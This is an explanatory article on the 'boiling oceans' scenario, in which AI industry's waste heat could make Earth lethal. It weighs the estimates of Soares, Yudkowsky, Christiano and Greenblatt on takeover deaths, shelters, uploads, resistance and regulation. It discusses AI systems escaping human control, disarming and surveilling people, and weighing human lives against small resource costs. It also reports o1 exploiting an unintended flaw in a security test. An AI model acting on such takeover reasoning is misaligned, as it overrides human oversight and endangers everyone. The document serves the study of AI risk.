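Energy use could rise far above today's 20 TW before physics forced it into space. Ten times today's power would warm Earth by about 0.3 °C, and a hundred times by 3 or 4 °C. The larger increase would greatly harm people but barely affect machines. One argument about the long-term future holds that energy use must move into space once demand rises much above today's level, but its own estimate, which leaves out feedbacks, is that about 1,700 TW would cause only 0.7 °C of warming.

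An AI that wanted to keep people alive would have reason to move off Earth when its power use reached a few hundred or a few thousand terawatts, depending on how much warming it accepted. If it cared only about its machines, heat might not force it to leave until a runaway greenhouse threatened, at 600 times today's power use or more. Its power use could therefore pass through the entire lethal range before heat forced it to leave, although cost or lack of land could make it leave sooner.

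The argument holds for much larger amounts of power. The Sun emits about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. Fusing all the deuterium in the sea would release only as much energy as the Sun emits in half a day. In space, an AI can also keep adding radiators as it adds computers. Forethought estimates that computing there could grow to a billion times the limit on Earth.

Computers in low orbit would still send some of their heat to Earth. In Forethought's formula, Earth fills a quarter of a panel's view, so up to a quarter of the heat the panel radiates would strike the planet. About 28,000 TW of computing in low orbits could add as much heat as 7,000 TW on the ground. Orbits farther out would avoid this.

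Zhu and Zhu point out that rockets release heat too, so a satellite has to run long enough to offset the heat from its launch. Starship burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane per flight, which releases about 330 megajoules for each kilogram of cargo. If a satellite weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt, its launch releases as much heat as its computers would in five months. Over five years, the satellite would keep about 12 times that much heat off Earth.

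Launching all the satellites from Earth would be much harder at power levels in the lethal range. At the same mass per kilowatt, 7,000 TW of orbital computing would weigh 280 billion tonnes and need nearly two billion Starship flights. The fuel for those flights would contain more energy than all the world's remaining oil and gas. An AI would have to make fuel artificially, design much lighter satellites, or build most of them from material on the Moon, asteroids or other planets.

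### How much time running Earth hot would save

If an AI could eventually use the Sun's full output, the few thousand terawatts available on Earth would matter mainly for reaching that point sooner. In an online discussion of the boiling-oceans scenario, one contributor agreed that boiling the oceans makes sense for an advanced civilization that wants to expand as fast as possible, but guessed that it would save several days. The contributor thought a few months was plausible and ruled out more than several years.

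The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, similarly guessed that keeping Earth livable would delay an AI by "more like a month than a year". Neither estimate comes with a calculation.

Suppose that two AIs have each reached 600 TW on Earth, enough for 1 °C of warming. The cautious one stops growing there and uses its industry to start a self-expanding one in space. The other first grows to 20,000 TW on Earth, about five more doublings, and then starts a space industry 33 times as large. If industry doubles in a time D_Earth on the ground and D_space in space, the second AI reaches any later size sooner by

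time saved = 5 × (D_space − D_Earth).

| Doubling time on Earth | Doubling time in space | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
| 1 month | 2 months | 5 months |
| 1 week | 2 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 10 days | 11 days | 5 days |
| 1 year | 1 year | None |

Running Earth hot saves time only if industry grows faster on Earth than in space. If it saves only days, then either industry grows extremely fast or space industry doubles almost as quickly as industry on Earth.

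Earth has the advantage at first because it already has factories, air, water and concentrated ores. Space has steadier sunlight and plenty of room. The advantage may shift to space just as Earth becomes dangerously hot. By then there would be no land left for more solar panels, and nuclear plants would probably take longer to build. Going from 7,000 to 20,000 TW takes only one and a half doublings, so even if each doubling took a year longer in space, doing this last expansion on Earth would save just 18 months.

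A larger start on Earth would save more time under some of the slower plans for space industry. In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculated how quickly machines could take Mercury apart and turn it into solar collectors around the Sun. They assumed that each batch would take five years to mine, refine and place, and would then power the next. On that basis, the job would take 31 years. A start on Earth large enough to let the machines skip one cycle would save five years.

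Under the cube rule, running a dry, bare planet at 373 kelvins gives a 2.2-fold gain, slightly more than one doubling. By the same reasoning, that gain is worth about 13 months of growth if industry doubles every year, or five weeks if it doubles every month. Losses at power stations would reduce this by about 40 percent.

A very short sprint might end before it warmed Earth much. If power use doubled every month, the planet's surface would be only about half a degree warmer on average when waste heat passed 20,000 TW, because the ocean would have absorbed most of the heat. At that power, average warming would take about five more years to reach 12 °C. But if the machines were all on land, the continents could warm by more than 20 °C within months. The number of deaths would depend heavily on where the machines were and how soon they shut down.

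### When a short lead would still matter

A patient AI with no rivals would lose almost nothing by waiting. The Sun should keep shining for about five billion years, so by waiting a month the AI would miss one part in 60 billion of the Sun's remaining output. Whether it would accept even that loss for people's sake depends on its goals.

A short delay could matter more to an AI that has rivals. Christiano argues that a society as a whole gains little by going a few days faster, but one competitor can gain a much larger share of the total. For example, in the table's second and third rows, industry takes twice as long to double in space as on Earth, and the AI that runs Earth hot ends up with a space industry almost six times as large as its rival's at any given date. This advantage is the same whether the lead is five months or five weeks, but it disappears if the two doubling times are equal.

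Rivalry could also make space less attractive. Forethought expects orbital data centres to protect data well but be easy to see and destroy. An AI at war might prefer machines underground or under the sea, even if orbit offered more power.

Such a contest might not last long enough to heat the planet. Soares expects that one AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage, which would keep fights over resources short. The contributor to the online discussion expects rivals to have found ways to make binding agreements by the time anyone could boil the oceans. Both views are guesses about systems that don't exist yet, and an agreement would protect people only if it limited heat on Earth.

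Impatience would have a similar effect even without a rival. An AI that cared only about computing done in the next year would lose a twelfth of that time to a one-month delay. Christiano mentions AIs that heavily discount the future, and others that want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre. Those that want to use Earth would gain nothing by moving to space, but would still have a reason to avoid a runaway greenhouse effect.

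Slow access to space could matter more than either. An AI waiting for rockets, permits or a lunar factory could keep growing on Earth without giving anything up. If its industry doubled five times during the wait, it would save five doubling times in space, even if industry grew equally fast in both places. American approvals now limit Starship to 145 launches a year, which Forethought estimates would carry only about half a gigawatt of computing. A chain of satellite collisions could also make some orbits unusable.

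A footnote in Forethought's short version of the analysis describes how this might happen in an industrial explosion. Pressure to grow quickly could lead companies to burn oil and gas on Earth first, delaying the move to space for a "one time boost". Fossil fuels would run out in less than three years at 7,000 TW, so delaying the move any longer would require nuclear energy.

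## The argument that AI would kill humanity by boiling the oceans

Writers on AI risk usually mention lethal heat as one example of the broader claim that powerful AI systems indifferent to people would kill them as a side effect of pursuing other goals. Physicists can calculate how much power would be lethal, but the rest of the argument depends on the AI systems' goals and on whether people could stop the systems or survive the heat.

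### How heat came into the debate

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, made the broader claim in 2023 in *But why would the AI kill us?*. The post gives several reasons why people would die if an AI didn't care about them at all. The AI could burn plants and animals for energy, or surround the Sun with solar collectors, leaving Earth to freeze. It might also kill people to stop them from building a rival AI. None of these reasons involves waste heat.

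Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, raised a danger closer to the boiling-oceans scenario in a reply to the post. He thought the risk that "byproducts of rapid industrialization trash Earth's climate" was more believable and much more important than the risk from the solar collectors.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, made the broader claim to a wider audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Reviews suggest that the book presents heat as one of several possible causes of death. According to The Listener, a New Zealand magazine, in one scenario a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, boils the oceans dry by using them as coolant. *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, a critical review in Mindplex, says the book argues that waste heat or industrial byproducts alone could make Earth uninhabitable.

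Yudkowsky was more specific on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork. He said that if AI systems kept adding fusion plants and computing centres, they would reach the limit on how much heat Earth can radiate, and "the humans get cooked in a very literal sense". Briefly's *Forget woke chatbots* quotes the remark.

The book's main argument doesn't depend on heat. If Anyone Builds It's *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the book's website, describes the most likely outcome as an AI consuming Earth for resources, and doesn't mention temperature. In an interview, The Great Simplification's *TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript* (2025), Soares argues more generally that most goals are easier to achieve in a transformed world, and that people could survive very few transformations because they need a narrow range of conditions.

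Waste heat from machines could kill people without boiling away the oceans used as coolant. If machines used 7,000 TW and put all their heat into evaporating seawater, they would evaporate about 90,000 cubic kilometres a year, roughly a fifth of what the Sun already evaporates from the sea. Nearly all of that water would fall back as rain, so the oceans would stay full while the planet warmed to a deadly temperature.

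Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman include a related danger in their 2025 taxonomy of ways AI could cause omnicide, the killing of all or nearly all people. They list the possibility that industrial growth kills everyone even though no person or AI intended it.

### Five premises

As an argument for human extinction, the boiling-oceans scenario needs all of these to be true:

1. AI systems escape effective human control.
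2. Their industry grows until it uses several hundred times as much power as people use now.
3. Enough of that industry stays on Earth.
4. Nobody with power over the machines limits their heat.
5. People don't stay alive some other way, such as in cooled shelters.

If AI systems escaped control, the waste heat from their industry could reach the lethal range within 12 to 22 years of full automation, assuming the industry grew at the rates estimated for a robot economy. At past growth rates, it would take about three centuries. The AI systems would have the most reason to keep their industry on Earth if they had rivals, were impatient, or could not yet build quickly in space.

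Even if each remaining premise is likely, the whole argument can be unlikely. If the last four each had a 70 percent chance of being true, given the ones before, the chance that all four were true would be only 24 percent. But a low chance of death from heat would not mean that people are safe, since Soares and Yudkowsky think an AI would have several other reasons to kill humans.

### What it would cost to spare people

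The fullest estimate of these chances comes from *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. Greenblatt considers how many people would die if misaligned AI systems, whose goals badly conflict with what their developers intended, seized effectively all power. Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

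Greenblatt agrees with Soares that an AI with no reason at all to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a byproduct of industrial growth. Boiling the oceans is Greenblatt's first example of how this could happen. They disagree about how likely an AI is to have no such reason.

Greenblatt thinks even a slight reason might be enough for AI systems to spare people, because doing so would take so few of their resources. Keeping people alive would probably delay industrial growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI systems would probably lose well under a billionth of the resources they would eventually control, mostly because of this delay. Most of those resources lie beyond the solar system.

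Even an AI confined to the solar system would give up little power by limiting its heat on Earth. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. If an AI could use all of that but gave up 7,000 TW on Earth to keep the planet cool, it would lose one part in 54 billion of its power.

Training might leave an AI with some concern for people, which would give it a slight reason to spare them. It might also expect to meet aliens who would reward it for having kept people alive. Greenblatt includes a stranger possibility, acausal trade, in which parties that can never communicate still cooperate because each can predict what the other would do. For example, a civilization elsewhere might reward AIs that spare their makers, and an AI that predicted this might spare people in return.

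Christiano had made much the same case in the reply to Soares, guessing that an AI could increase its resources by only a billionth to a trillionth by killing everyone. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on goals they care little about, such as respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. If an AI had a similar mix of weak preferences, some might favour keeping people alive and others might favour killing them. Christiano argued that with so few resources at stake, even tiny preferences in either direction would decide what the AI did.

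Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50 percent. He thought the most likely causes were wars between AI systems, killing during the takeover itself, and AI preferences that conflict with human survival. He considered each of these more likely than an AI killing people because it didn't care about them. Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September 2026 and wrote that if people permanently lost control of superintelligence, "then most people could die", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

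### When slight concern would not be enough

Greenblatt describes several situations in which an AI with slight concern for people would let them die anyway. In one, the AI is impatient. If a month's delay meant losing more than about a millionth of everything the AI valued, a very weak wish to spare people might not outweigh the loss.

That requires a lot of patience. An AI that valued each year just 0.0012 percent less than the year before would lose a millionth of the value by waiting a month. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, which is low for human investors, it would lose nearly a thousandth. Greenblatt replies that impatient AIs are less likely to take over, because much of what they wanted would have lost its value by the time they succeeded. They would also be more willing to accept a deal from people.

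Competition is another exception, and it matters especially for heat because the whole planet shares the warming. If ten rival AIs each ran industries of 700 TW, the total would be 7,000 TW. An AI that shut down all its machines would lose everything it had on Earth but lower the final warming only from about 12 °C to just under 11 °C. An AI with slight concern for people would have little reason to do this alone. It might join an agreement that bound all ten, but if the others didn't care about people, they could set the limit at whatever temperature suited their machines.

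An AI might also fail to act on something it cares about only slightly. Greenblatt points out that human organisations almost never do a good job of pursuing very small goals that need few resources and are unrelated to their main work, because somebody has to notice and organise each one. AI systems managing a huge industrial expansion might do better. Heat would be easy to neglect, because temperature lags far behind power when industry grows fast. An AI that waited for visible harm would have to switch off most of its machines, and would lose much more than if it had stopped earlier.

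### How Greenblatt gets to 15 percent

Greenblatt turns these considerations into rough probabilities, all of which assume that an AI takeover has happened.

| Outcome | Greenblatt's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI systems have at least a slight motive to keep people alive | 85% |
| That motive exists but isn't enough | 15–20% of those cases |
| Industrial growth kills a large share of people | 25% |
| Industrial growth kills everyone | 15% |
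| Everyone dies, from any cause | 25% |

If the motive exists 85 percent of the time and works in 85 percent of those cases, it protects people about 72 percent of the time. Greenblatt lowers the remaining 28 percent to 25 percent because some AI systems might not want rapid growth. In two fifths of that 25 percent, a large share of people would die but some would survive.

Greenblatt considers the other routes to extinction less likely, giving a 4 percent chance that AI systems would actively want everyone dead and a 5 percent chance that the takeover itself would kill everyone if industrial growth did not. Combining these with the 15 percent gives about 23 percent, close to Greenblatt's rounded total of 25. If outcomes that kill only some people are included, the expected death toll is about half of everyone alive.

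Even on Greenblatt's assumptions, the 15 percent is an upper limit on the risk from heat, because it also covers AI systems that consume the biosphere for energy and materials, take the whole planet apart, or kill people who are slightly in the way. Greenblatt doesn't estimate how much of it comes from heat. Estimating the risk of dying this way in any given year would also require multiplying the 15 percent by the chance of a takeover.

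The result depends mostly on the 85 percent at the top of the table, and others put that number far lower. One reader who replied to Greenblatt put the chance that AI systems would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent. Replacing 85 percent with 15 in the same arithmetic raises the chance that industrial growth would kill a large share of people to well over 80 percent. Nobody can measure this number for systems that don't exist yet. One commenter on Soares's post first gave a 50 percent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people, then lowered it to about 20 percent after further thought.

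### A small cost is still a cost

Yudkowsky's reply to arguments from cheapness starts with sunlight. Some people who want to speed up AI development say that superintelligent AIs would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, calculates what Earth's share would cost an AI that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers

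πR² ÷ 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² ÷ (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

of the sky, where R is Earth's radius and d its distance from the Sun, both in metres. Leaving a gap of that size would cost the AI 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its income. For the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, with a fortune of $170 billion, the same fraction is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but that gives the stranger no reason to expect the money.

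On the same scale, keeping Earth's machines below 7,000 TW would cost about $3. Yudkowsky's point about $77 also applies to $3. A rich agent can afford only a tiny fraction of all the small things it could buy, so it will pay for a particular one only if it wants it, and being rich makes it hardly any more likely to want it.

This is a good answer to anyone who argues only that sparing people would take few resources. It doesn't contradict Greenblatt, who also thinks that an AI with no motive to spare people would let them die. The motive just doesn't have to be as strong when sparing them takes so few resources.

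Yudkowsky also doubts that people could protect themselves by trading with an AI. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But this rule assumes that both countries continue to exist, and it doesn't show that the stronger one gains more by trading than by taking the weaker one's land. When cars replaced horses, the work of many horses was no longer worth the hay they ate. People would likewise have to offer an AI something worth more to it than the extra power it could use on a hotter planet.

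An AI might also be content with a few gigawatts, in which case nobody would need to limit its heat. Yudkowsky expects AI companies to replace such a system with a more ambitious one, because ambitious systems solve harder problems and earn more money. The essay cites a security test in which the server that OpenAI's o1 model was meant to break into had failed to start. The model found another flaw, used it to start the server itself, and retrieved the answer from it. The test is evidence that the model persisted at a set task, but much weaker evidence that a future AI would want unlimited power. Still, a single ambitious AI among many modest ones would be enough to overheat the planet if nobody stopped it.

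### Whether weak preferences would protect people

Soares and Yudkowsky also argue that it is very hard to make an AI care about people even slightly. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, Yudkowsky compares this to a computer that runs Windows 11 a tiny fraction of the time and an old operating system otherwise. Someone would still have to write all of Windows 11, and an AI that cared about people a tiny amount would likewise need a complete and correct idea of what caring about people means.

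*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, explains how an AI could have a preference about people that didn't benefit them. Its preferences would affect one another. People who want to conserve nature might still remove the parasites that cause animals agony if they could. Similarly, an AI that wanted to conserve people might edit them to suit its other preferences. It might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity to end. It might decide that every living thing counts almost equally and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals on Earth.

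These examples give more reason to worry about the quality of human life under an AI than to expect death from heat. An AI that kept edited people in a small enclosed world would still have to keep them cool. Even an AI that wanted to preserve forests, coral reefs or nematodes in the wild, rather than people, would have to limit Earth's temperature, which would incidentally protect people from the heat.

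Another commenter on Soares's post suggests that AI systems trained on human culture could pick up a general respect for the boundaries of other beings, which might be easier to produce than affection. Such systems would not want to create people if none existed, but they would avoid harming the people already here. Soares responds to hopes of this sort by arguing that an AI's values would change as it became more capable and reflected on them, so respect that protected people early on might not last. Competition could also eliminate this respect if AI systems without it grew faster and replaced those that had it.

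When Christiano pressed the point, Soares partly conceded it. Soares thought an AI was moderately likely to care a little about something resembling people, but expected it to build an improved imitation of them, and counts that outcome as death. Soares also found it plausible that an AI would save records of people's brains and sell them to aliens. Their disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as survival.

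### Shelters and uploads

An AI could let the planet overheat and still keep people alive. Greenblatt warns that very slight concern for people might not stop an AI from boiling the oceans, because moving them into a shelter would take fewer resources than preserving Earth. Uploading them, which means scanning their brains and running them as software, would take even fewer. Greenblatt estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources, and that uploads would take perhaps a trillionth.

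Sheltering everyone would take a small share of such an economy's energy. Yudkowsky notes that eight billion human bodies run on 0.8 TW. Cooling everyone and growing their food under lamps would take about 90 TW, a little over 1 percent of a 7,000 TW economy. It would be harder to build the shelters in time, move people into them and keep them supplied for as long as the machines ran. An AI that cared only slightly about humans might shelter just a few thousand, which would prevent extinction but leave billions to die.

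Organised groups might also survive 12 °C of warming without help by living on high plateaus and polar coasts, if the AI left those places alone. When the interviewer for The Great Simplification asked whether even people near the North Pole would die, Soares said yes. Heat alone could kill them only if the planet warmed by well over 20 °C, so at the lower end of the lethal range, Soares would be right only if something else killed the last survivors.

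Uploading depends on technology that nobody has. If a simulated brain needed 10¹⁶ operations a second, as Sharma assumes in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, running eight billion of them at today's efficiency would take about 80 TW, slightly less than feeding and cooling their bodies would take. With chips 200 times as efficient, it would take 0.4 TW. Uploads could also run on computers in space, so an AI would not need to keep Earth cool for them to survive.

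Whether uploading counts as survival is a philosophical question. Greenblatt counts people who agree to it, or would accept it on reflection, as survivors and everyone else as dead. Someone who believes that a copy of a person's brain is a different person would count everyone who was uploaded as dead. Agreement would also mean little if the alternative were to stay on an overheating planet. And an uploaded population could still fare badly. If Anyone Builds It describes a scenario on its website in which an AI puts digitized brains into a simulated world and then ignores them, and the first to master the software become permanent dictators of that world.

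### Whether people would fight back

In the usual boiling-oceans scenario, people die passively while machines multiply around them. One critic of Greenblatt's estimates argued in 2026 that this is unrealistic because people who expected the oceans to boil would resist desperately. Either they would defeat the AI before it became too strong, or the AI would exterminate them to remove the threat, so waste heat would not kill them in either case.

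The critic argued that people would die from heat only if an AI disempowered them almost instantly and had a very particular degree of concern for them. It would have to care enough to take over without killing them, even if that took more resources, but not enough to mind killing billions of them later. Few plausible sets of preferences include that degree of concern.

The critic also expects that an AI would kill either very few people or nearly everyone. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it is defeated. Human defences against an AI might fail in the same abrupt way. Similarly, most plane accidents kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. The critic estimated that an AI takeover would kill about 89 percent of people on average, compared with Greenblatt's estimate of 50 percent.

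The objection is strongest if the AI is fairly weak. Even if industry doubled every year, people would see power stations and factories spreading for years before the heat became deadly. An AI that depended on human workers or feared human armies could not ignore their reaction. Soares argues in his original post that the AI would have a further reason to strike first, because people left alone could build a rival AI.

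A very powerful AI might not need to kill anyone. Christiano argued that even a moderately advanced civilization could make itself almost perfectly safe from humanity using much less than a trillionth of its resources. It could disarm people, watch them and prevent them from building computers. People might resist as desperately as the critic expects and still fail, without giving the AI a reason to exterminate them. They would then still be alive when the heat became deadly.

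People might also lose control too gradually to notice when to resist. AI systems could run more and more of an economy that made their owners rich and supplied nearly everyone with food, medicine and income. Shutting down the machines to prevent a later disaster would then cause an immediate one, and many people would oppose a rebellion against the systems that fed them. The critic's argument is about open conflict, so it has less force against this version, which needs no sudden seizure of power. But a gradual loss of control also gives people more time to demand limits on heat while they still have some influence.

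### Whether ordinary regulation would stop the heating

Governments already regulate power stations and pollution, so one might expect them to limit waste heat long before it killed most people. A worldwide limit of 600 TW would allow thirty times today's energy use with about 1 °C of eventual warming. The limit would be fairly easy to check, because nobody could hide an industry releasing 7,000 TW, as much heat as more than two million large nuclear power stations. Waste heat also stops when the machines stop, so governments that acted late could still prevent most of the warming.

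Regulation could fail even if people remained in charge. A country that used 100 TW would keep all the benefits but warm the whole planet by less than 0.2 °C, so each country would prefer the others to cut back. The same problem has slowed efforts to limit carbon dioxide. But people would have strong reasons to act before heat reached lethal levels everywhere. Tens of terawatts concentrated in one region could make it unlivable, and less than half the power needed to make heat lethal everywhere would warm the planet by several degrees, causing enormous damage.

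It is hard to see how growth could continue to 7,000 TW with governments in control. This objection does not apply to the boiling-oceans argument, which assumes that AI systems have already escaped human control. A heat limit works only if someone can enforce it against whoever runs the machines. If AI systems controlled the power stations, factories and weapons, a parliament could pass a heat limit but could not shut down any reactor without their cooperation.

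Trusting regulation to prevent lethal heating means predicting that people will keep control of AI. That prediction may well be right, which would be enough to make the scenario unlikely. If people lost control, a heat limit would survive only if the AI systems chose to keep it, or if people had built it into them firmly enough to outlast human control.
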